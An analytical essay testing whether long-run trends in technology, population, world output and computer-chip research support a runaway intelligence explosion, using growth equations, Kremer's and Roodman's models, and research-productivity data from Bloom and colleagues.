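# Do technological progress and the automation of labour point to runaway AI capability?

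## The argument from technological progress and automation to superintelligence

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself at an accelerating rate and soon far exceeds human intelligence. The singularity thesis is the claim that this turning point is coming. On most accounts, it would lead to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about the idea since the 1950s. One argument for the thesis starts from economic history. Technology has improved for a very long time, and machines have taken over one kind of human work after another. If both trends continue, machines should at some point take over the work of improving machines, and human researchers would then no longer determine how fast technology improves.

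Written out as a chain, this trend argument has five steps:

1. Technology keeps improving.
2. Machines keep taking over more human labour. (Automation, here, is the transfer of a task from human labour to machines.)
3. Labour-time per unit, meaning the hours of human work needed to make one unit of a product, falls, and this frees resources for further improvement.
4. The work of improving AI is itself labour, and machines take it over in turn.
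5. Each round of improvement makes the next round faster.

If all five hold, AI ends up at superintelligence, and gets there fast.

### Where the steps come from

Steps 4 and 5 were the first to be proposed. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, the British statistician Irving John Good (1959) imagined a machine costing about $100 million that was good enough to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then occur, machines would take on all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Labour was therefore part of the argument from the beginning, but Good treated the end of human work as a result of the explosion, whereas the trend argument treats it as a gradual process that leads to the explosion.

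Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined how engineers might build such a machine. They would first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, something with that of a baby. For a small percentage increase in cost, they would then reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

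The most quoted version of the argument is a short passage in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but this does little to weaken his argument, which doesn't rely on a trend in technological progress. The argument would be just as good or bad if technology had stood still for a thousand years before someone built the machine.

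The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the trends into the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He observed that computer hardware had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades. Largely on that basis, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years (step 1), and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Among the symptoms to watch for on the way, he listed automation moving into "higher and higher level jobs", with the truly productive work falling to an ever smaller and more elite fraction of humanity (step 2). He then described the loop, in which greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed the argument further. Step 3 is treated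 most fully in economics, for instance in Marx's account of how machinery shrinks necessary labour-time, the part of the working day in which workers produce the equivalent of their own means of living.

### Why the trends do not imply the loop

Anyone can check steps 1 to 3 by tracking prices, machines and working hours over time, and can believe all of them without holding any view about AI. Suppose a country has a fixed number of engineers, say a thousand, who cut the labour time per unit in every trade by 3 per cent a year. Labour time halves about every 23 years, and machines take over task after task. Workers who no longer have to weave or harvest take longer holidays, or make things that nobody had time to make before. Steps 1 to 3 can stay true in this country indefinitely while the engineers are still people and the pace is still 3 per cent a year.

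Step 4 also requires that machines can do the engineers' job. The trends give this some support. Engineering is a kind of labour, and machines have taken over so many kinds that it would be a little strange if they stopped just short of this one. But this means extrapolating from the tasks machines have taken over to a different sort of task, and people quite possibly automated the easy tasks first.

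The argument can also be circular. In his own essay, Vinge considered what would happen if the singularity never came. He thought hardware progress would begin to level off because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work it requires. If he is right, step 1 depends on step 4 in the long run. Someone who argues from indefinite hardware progress to the automation of design has therefore already assumed that design will be automated.

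Step 5 is a further claim, about how much each machine adds. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, which designs one 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's premise requires, but none is as much as 22 per cent better than the first. (This would still count as an explosion under the definition in *The Singularity* (2012), a philosophical overview of the debate, which requires only that each AI create a more intelligent one up to some limit.) Good did have a view about the amounts. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, then fairly probably they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He also called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling at an uninspired level. His claim that an explosion would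 "unquestionably" follow depends heavily on these two guesses.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection in economists' terms. They distinguish R&D automatability, where AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers and at equal cost, from self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Good inferred the intelligence explosion directly from something like automatability. They point out that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if progress is limited by some input that AI cannot supply.

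Even very rapid growth in the inputs to AI leaves open whether its capabilities will run away. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind AI by roughly ten every year. Capabilities would also grow exponentially if they rose in proportion to that computing power, but only linearly if each fixed gain required another tenfold increase. They think either is possible, or anything in between.

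### Doubling times and the growth law

Much of the disagreement about step 5 is over what happens to doubling times. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate is constant and every doubling takes equally long. The measure grows about a thousandfold in ten years and about a millionfold in twenty, but it never becomes infinite.

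Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and that each later doubling again takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24 \text{ months.}$$

If the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the doublings shorten fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date. Almost all of the growth comes near the end. After a year the quantity has only doubled, just as it would under exponential growth with a one-year doubling time. The tenth doubling finishes about 17 hours before the two years are up, and the twentieth about a minute before.

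One equation covers both cases and the slower ones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^p$$

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and p measures how strongly the level affects the speed. When A is 1 per cent higher, improvement is about p per cent faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A to the power p − 1. If p is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If p equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, and the formula gives an infinite A at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same three regimes as "fizzling out", a "knife-edge" and self-sustaining acceleration.

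Each doubling takes 2 to the power 1 − p times as long as the one before it, which makes it easy to see what a given p means. With the first doubling set at 12 months:

| p | First four doublings (months) | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | never |
| 0.9 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | about 15 years |
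| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

The border at 1 is mathematically sharp. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the solutions for many such laws. With p at 0.999, the quantity grows like the thousandth power of time, which is enormous but finite at every date, while with p at 1.001 it has a singularity. The border is much harder to see in data. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 have opposite long-run outcomes, but after three doublings they differ by only a few months, in a quantity that nobody can measure very precisely. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses this to defend a model that ends in a finite-time singularity, arguing that the exponential trends of its day were fully consistent with the model. That is a fair defence, but such trends are also consistent with there being no runaway at all.

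The equation also shows how step 4 can be true while step 5 is false. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the total feedback is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which exists whoever does the research. Automating research adds the second, because better AI then does some of the discovering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first part is 0.3. If automation adds 0.5, the total is 0.8, and AI research goes faster than it would with human researchers alone but still slows down in percentage terms. If automation adds 0.9, the total is 1.2 and the process runs away. The value of p can also change. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback will probably weaken as bottlenecks appear, in which case a real acceleration could still be temporary.

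### Three things called a singularity

In the mathematical sense, a "singularity" occurs when a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. People also use the word for a growth rate that keeps rising indefinitely. Vinge used it for the arrival of superintelligence. He quoted a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, recorded by Stanislaw Ulam, about ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge objected that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

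The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has changed in the same way. Good explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger claim. Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, although writers now use the word for any rapid take-off of AI.

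Infinity, superintelligence and lasting acceleration can each happen without the other two. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how three researchers in 1960 fitted a curve to world population that becomes infinite on a particular date, and AI has no part in it. Infinity is harder to separate from lasting acceleration, because a curve has to speed up to reach infinity by a fixed date. But the acceleration stops at that date, and nearly all of it can come just before. Under one law in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the speed of improvement grows exponentially with A. With time measured in years, A can be 0 a year before the singularity, about 6 a day before and still only about 17 one second before.

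Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite by any particular date. If the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Every doubling is shorter than the last, as step 5 requires, but the total time still grows without limit. Ten doublings take about 35 months, a hundred take 62, and a thousand take 90, so the quantity is finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a smooth version of this, in which the speed of improvement is A times the logarithm of A. Acceleration need not bring superintelligence either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability) keeps accelerating while capabilities approach a hard ceiling.

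Progress does not have to accelerate to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence lies at some finite level, any growth that does not level off will reach it. If, purely for illustration, that level is a thousand times that of today's AI and the first doubling takes 12 months, reaching it takes just under two years with p at 2, ten years with p at 1, and about 75 years with p at 0.5, where each doubling is slower than the one before. *The Singularity* uses the term "AI+ Thesis" for the position that greater-than-human AI is likely but will not set off a recursive explosion. It suggests that the practical consequences might differ little from those of a full explosion.

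The singularity thesis combines acceleration with superintelligence, but it does not require anything to become infinite, so the fact that nothing physical does so is no refutation. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend a hyperbolic curve into an S-shape long before the date when it would reach infinity, as usually happens in finite natural systems. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* examines a model whose developers read the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. The thesis requires only that the acceleration last long enough to carry AI far past human ability before the curve bends. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive through steady progress does not bear on whether the acceleration will last that long.

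World population and output test steps 1 and 5. Computer chips test whether step 1 comes with the growing returns that step 5 needs. Marx's theory of machinery tests steps 2 and 3, while weaving and working hours test whether the labour saved in step 3 goes into further improvement. The United States economy since 1950 tests whether steps 2 and 3 speed up growth. AI companies' own research tests step 4, and the recent calculations of the feedback loop test step 5.

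## World population and output: a growth trend that pointed to infinity in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to world population. They published it in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the date on which their formula makes the population infinite. That date has passed, and UA.News was among the outlets that reported the forecast had failed (*Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026).

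The formula's failure helps test the trend argument, because the formula describes the kind of growth that step 5 needs and it fitted about two thousand years of history. We can therefore ask what drove the acceleration and why it stopped.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception, because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They collected 24 estimates of past world population, and their best fit was

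$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left before the end date halves. In the growth law dA/dt = A^p, this corresponds to a p of almost exactly 2.

The choice of a Friday the 13th was partly a joke. The fit had a margin of five and a half years on either side, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. As a forecast of the following decades, though, the formula did rather well:

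| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8 |

The recorded population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and DeLong (1998) put the population at 6 billion in the late 1990s. Until 1990, the population was above the formula's prediction. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it fell below in about 1993.

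The acceleration had ended long before that. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required growth of 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 53 per cent in 2025. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, the population got ahead of the formula's curve, and it took about 25 years of slowing growth to fall back to it. Stuart Umpleby's bibliography lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". This was true, but growth had by then been slowing for almost twenty years. Anyone who looks for step 5 in a graph of AI progress could be misled in the same way, because a quantity can stay on or above an accelerating curve long after it has stopped accelerating.

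### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory of why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Kremer supplied one with two links.

The first link is that more people produce more ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people. Kremer applies this to the world rather than to single countries because ideas spread across borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technologies invented by at least as many people.

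The second link, from ideas back to people, comes from Malthus. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per head is back at its old level. How many more people a given improvement supports depends on land's share of output. If that share is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this link across countries and found that before industrialisation better technology led to larger populations but not to much richer ones.

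Together, the two links make the growth rate of population proportional to population, as in the doomsday equation. Kremer checked this against 37 periods going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. The result barely changed when he dropped everything before 200 BC, but when he gave longer periods more weight, the share of the variation in growth rates explained by population fell from 92 to 62 per cent.

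Many processes could produce a rising curve like this, so the fit is fairly weak evidence about the cause. Kremer found better evidence by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's model, the feedback between population and technology eventually stops on its own. A growing population improves technology faster, but people can only raise children so quickly. Technology eventually grows faster than population, and income per head starts to rise. As families get richer, they have more surviving children up to a certain income and fewer beyond it, for reasons that include longer education and the rising value of parents' time, especially mothers' time. Population growth then falls because people are better off, without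 any need for famine or environmental collapse.

This is the demographic transition, and it fits the records reasonably well. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supply had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive, and that families had fewer children once survival improved, particularly as contraception and city life spread. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Origo cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Output kept growing, but societies used it to raise living standards rather than to support a proportionally larger population.

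A more general version of Kremer's model shows how much depends on this one link. Combining the historical record with modern growth rates, he arrives at roughly

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,N^{1.2}A^{0.4}$$

where A is the level of technology, N is the population and g is a constant for research productivity. The outcome depends on what N does:

- If the population is fixed, p is 0.4, and technological growth slows down in percentage terms.
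- If the population grows by 1 per cent a year whatever happens to technology, technology settles at steady growth of 2 per cent.
- If 1 per cent better technology brings 3 per cent more people, then N grows as the cube of A, the term in N contributes 3.6 to the exponent, and p is 4. This is explosive growth.

The research process is identical in all three cases, with the same diminishing returns. (Kremer chose the two exponents to match both the distant past and the present, so this match doesn't test the model.) *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* also argues that, in growth models generally, if research has diminishing returns, growth can be faster than exponential only if more output leads to more people.

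Kremer considered and rejected the possibility that technology sped up its own growth regardless of population. That would be the closest historical parallel to AI improving itself. For technology alone to explain the population record, p would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have made its growth eight times as fast, but it did not. Growth in income per head rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, and certainly did not exceed 3.5 per cent in the twentieth. Kremer concluded that p for technology alone is at most 1. A p that was 4 until recently and then dropped would also fit, but he found this contrived.

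If Kremer is right, the long acceleration supports step 5 only conditionally, because each round of improvement made the next one faster by adding people who could invent things. After the 1960s, step 1 continued, but step 5 no longer held for population.

### World output and the year 2047

World output stopped growing hyperbolically later than population did. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes both as growing hyperbolically from AD 1 to 1973, with output rising roughly as the square of population. By contrast, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds that output now grows almost exponentially, at a rate approaching about 2.5 per cent a year.

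David Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to extrapolate the long-run series. He preferred output to population because he considered it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars) gave a total output of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

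Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such figures. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) instead built a model in which random shocks such as epidemics and wars change the size of the economy, and later growth continues from the new level. The growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power, which he estimated at 0.55. Without shocks, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BC, the date at which output exploded varied enormously. In one of the runs he plotted, it exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. Actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

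Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not certain. But starting from 2019, the model gave a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion would ever happen. That probability is valid only if the equation is correct and stays correct, and the chance that it is wrong or stops holding is surely vastly larger.

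He was also the first to list the model's faults. He fitted it to the data up to each date and tested how well it predicted the next figure. If the model were right, the actual figures should scatter evenly across the predicted range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of that range, so the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were on the low side. His smoothed curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019, three times the pace of the previous two decades.

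Roodman argues that the projection deserves to be taken seriously because acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Standard economic models produce steady growth because they assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates set by factors outside the models. If higher output instead increases every input, including technology and labour, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy either explodes or decays. This is a fair point about the models, but since the demographic transition, higher output has mostly not led to more labour.

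Roodman did not expect infinite output either. New technology takes time to spread, and any such delay keeps output finite. In a simulation where growth also used up natural resources, the take-off exhausted them and output crashed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly smooth growth suggest, and that it could go sharply up or down. He named AI as the most plausible route to another explosion.

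### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described much the same history as a sequence of exponential growth modes. In his model, world output is the sum of the modes. All of them are present from the start, but the faster ones begin too small to notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large, slow sector of the economy doubles every 1,000 years, and a fast one, starting at a millionth of its size, doubles every 15 years. For a couple of centuries, total growth looks almost flat. After about 300 years the fast sector overtakes the slow one, and within a few decades the whole economy doubles roughly every 15 years. Growth accelerates sharply during the changeover and then stops accelerating.

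In Hanson's model these changeovers correspond to the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions. From their pattern he projected another mode, with a doubling time that, as Roodman summarises it, would be measured in days. This would be at least as dramatic as anything in Roodman's forecast, but the reasoning behind it is different. On a hyperbola, growth itself makes growth faster, all the time. On Hanson's reading growth can stay at one rate for centuries, so the steadiness of recent decades is what one would expect in the middle of a mode. The prediction of a new mode is an extrapolation from a handful of earlier transitions. (If ever faster modes kept following one another, Roodman points out, the sequence would end in a singularity as well.)

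The data probably can't decide between them, because the ancient figures are too poor. Roodman (2020) concedes that calling output over such a period "observed" stretches the truth. In *Estimating World GDP*, DeLong (1998) tried two methods of estimating income before 1820. One assumed that income was flat or grew at a constant rate, and the other worked backwards from population growth using a relationship found in modern data. The two gave very similar totals, which is reassuring about the income guesses. It also means that ancient output is largely ancient population multiplied by an assumption, so the output curve provides little independent confirmation of the population curve.

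The population figures are partly guesswork. Kremer, DeLong and Hanson all relied on estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early numbers, in a passage Roodman quotes, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the arrival of farming, Kremer's table has only three entries, for 10,000 BC, 5000 BC and 4000 BC, which could fit either a smooth curve or a sudden step.

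Where there are more figures, they show uneven growth. In Kremer's table, the growth rate was lower between AD 1 and 600 than between 4000 and 3000 BC, although the population was more than twenty times larger. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) treats such slow periods as interruptions, and calls growth hyperbolic for 89 per cent of the period it covers. Someone who prefers growth modes can just as easily treat the slow periods as the normal condition between revolutions.

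Kremer argued that random errors in the data would tend to hide his result rather than create it, since an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which would bias their figures against his result. Both arguments support his claim that growth has sped up over the very long run. The second is less helpful for choosing between a hyperbola and growth modes, because McEvedy and Jones may have shaped their estimates to fit the steps they expected.

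### Can AI restore the broken link?

Many who expect explosive growth accept that the demographic transition ended the acceleration, and build their argument on it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. He observes that over the last 10,000 years societies could accumulate labour as well as capital and technology. Rising output stopped adding to the supply of labour when richer societies stopped having more children. If AI systems could do people's work, a society could again turn output into workers by building computers to run them. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as converting money into researchers.

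Kremer's equation gives a rough idea of how strong the restored link would have to be. Let N now stand for the number of AI workers, and suppose that 1 per cent better technology leads to m per cent more of them. Then p is 0.4 + 1.2m, and growth is explosive if m is above 0.5. The estimate above puts m at about 3 in the farming era, so the link could be much weaker than it was then and still produce explosive growth. This assumes that Kremer's exponents carry over to AI research, which nobody has established.

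The AI workers must also be able to do essentially all the work that matters. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that machines must substitute for people closely enough. If they merely complement people, human labour remains scarce, and accumulating more machines cannot sustain growth by itself. There must also be enough energy and enough of the other hardware that computers need, which they assume rather than show. Even then, in their baseline, output growth rises towards the historical pace of improvement in computing, 20 to 30 per cent a year. That would transform the world economy, but it would be a faster steady rate, closer to one of Hanson's new modes than to a hyperbola.

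*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. The human loop could never have done this, because raising a worker takes most of two decades, so the doomsday equation would have failed even if birth rates had never fallen. Copying an AI system takes far less time, although new chips and power stations still take years to build. The singularity thesis only requires the AI loop to become much faster than the human one, which could happen without the loop's duration approaching zero.

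We cannot tell from the historical curve whether these conditions will hold. All the workers behind it were human, so it contains no information about how many AI workers an extra unit of output would buy, or how good they would be at research. Its excellent fit in 1960 also gave no sign that the link from output to population growth was about to break. The slower growth since then also comes from an economy of human workers, so it is only weak evidence that AI could not restore that link.

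## Computer chips: steady progress bought with growing research effort

Economists have measured both the progress in computer chips and the research effort that went into it. We can therefore work out how much effort each round of improvement took, and whether the chips could in principle have supplied the effort for the next round themselves. The population record doesn't show how much research an extra unit of output would fund, because nobody measured the research.

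### Moore's law and the year 2045

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny electrical switches that do the computing, doubles about every two years. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is about 33 million times as many, or 25 doublings in 50 years. No example better supports step 1 of the trend argument, that technology keeps improving.

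Kurzweil based his AI forecasts on this kind of progress. His "law of accelerating returns" says that computing power grows exponentially, and he illustrated it with a chart that became famous. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, calls the record of futurology by extrapolation dismal but still finds the chart striking. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045, as Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) recount in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his most recent book on the subject.

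Predicting a singularity from the chart requires an assumption about how intelligence grows with computing power. Thorstad points out that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which few people would claim. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

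How bad this is for Kurzweil depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds by about ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and intelligence has no natural unit that would favour one over the other. Thorstad's evidence therefore shows that we can't infer a gain in intelligence directly from a gain in transistors, which is roughly what the 2045 date depends on, but it doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly. For step 5, it is more useful to ask how much additional research the additional computing power can do, which we can't determine from an Elo rating or a transistor count.

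Jin and colleagues describe the history of AI as a series of S-curves rather than an exponential. Each curve starts fast and flattens out until a theoretical breakthrough begins another. They fitted this model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s and concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024. Without a fundamental innovation, they expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040. But a count of systems doesn't measure what the systems can do. Ten mediocre systems would raise the curve more than one that could do a scientist's job, so this is weak evidence against a singularity.

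### Eighteen times the research effort

The chip industry treated each doubling in Moore's law as a target and greatly increased its spending to keep reaching it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues explain in the working-paper version (2017) how they arrived at the number. They collected the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patent records to estimate how much of the spending went on chips. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers. It is the number of graduates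 the money could have hired, although some of the money went on equipment and materials.

Dividing research spending by income matters because spending rises as an economy gets richer, even if the number of researchers stays the same. Spending alone would therefore make research look less and less productive. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether a fixed number of people can keep a technology growing at a steady percentage rate. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided that they earn less.

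Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers. A doubling every two years corresponds to growth of about 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 per cent from one year to the next. If a thousand researchers achieved this in 1971, it took 18,000 to do the same in 2014, so each contributed one-eighteenth as much. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

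The factor of 18 depends on whose research one counts. A narrower definition, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and one of the broader definitions gives 26. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's R&D in 1971, and much of its growth came from taking over work that other firms used to do. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that density grew at a constant rate, instead of measuring growth in each period. If Moore's law has slowed down, research productivity has fallen by more than they estimate.

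They compare the situation to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where one has to run as fast as possible to stay in the same place. Here the industry has to run faster and faster just to keep up the same growth. Soft Machines, in *Eroom's law strikes again*, argues that nobody can keep this up forever, and that it must explain a large part of the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power. ("Eroom" is Moore spelled backwards.)

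One might object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier draft questions treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it should be no surprise that it takes 25 times as many researchers (the draft's figure). The objection is reasonable, since on the figures for 1971 to 2014, a researcher at the end of the period added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as one at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues more or less concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

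The disagreement about what to call the finding doesn't change the numbers. Percentages are the right measure for the trend argument because Kurzweil's chart and most AI forecasts extrapolate a constant percentage rate of improvement. For chips, that rate held only because the number of researchers kept growing.

### The return on research

A more useful number for step 5 is the return on research, which is how many times a technology doubles when the research effort put into it doubles:

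$$\text{return on research} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

For chips this ratio is roughly 5, because density grew about 35 per cent a year and research effort about 7 per cent. Counting doublings gives about the same ratio, since density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled a little more than four times.

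The return depends less on the choice of firms than the factor of 18 does. The narrow definition of effort gives a return of about 7, the broad one gives 4.6, and even Intel's very large increase in spending gives 2.6. Bloom and colleagues also considered that researchers may duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number would less than double their discoveries. Ideas would then be getting harder to find somewhat more slowly than the fall in productivity suggests, but the measured return would still be 5.

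Their estimates for other technologies show how unusual chips are:

| Technology | Research productivity, change per year | Return on research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 0.14 to 0.22 |

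(The returns are the inverse of Bloom and colleagues' measure of diminishing returns, and the ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research spending.)

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the higher return. Productivity falls faster when each improvement makes the next one much harder, and also when people make improvements quickly. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only slightly harder, but there were a great many doublings. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept expanding chip research because computers are useful for almost everything, so better ones were worth the rising cost.

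The same data can support opposite conclusions about AI. Quoted alone, the eighteenfold fall in productivity makes chip research sound nearly exhausted, while the return of 5 makes it sound like an exceptionally good investment.

### If chips did the research

With a return of 5, each doubling of density takes about 15 per cent more work than the one before (2 to the power 1/5 is 1.15). If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, each doubling would therefore also have taken about 15 per cent longer. By 2014, chips would have been about a thousand times as dense as in 1971, rather than the actual figure of about three million times. In the growth law from the first section, a constant research effort gives a p of 0.8, so the percentage growth rate falls. Moore's law therefore does not support the idea that technological progress speeds up, or even keeps its pace, by itself.

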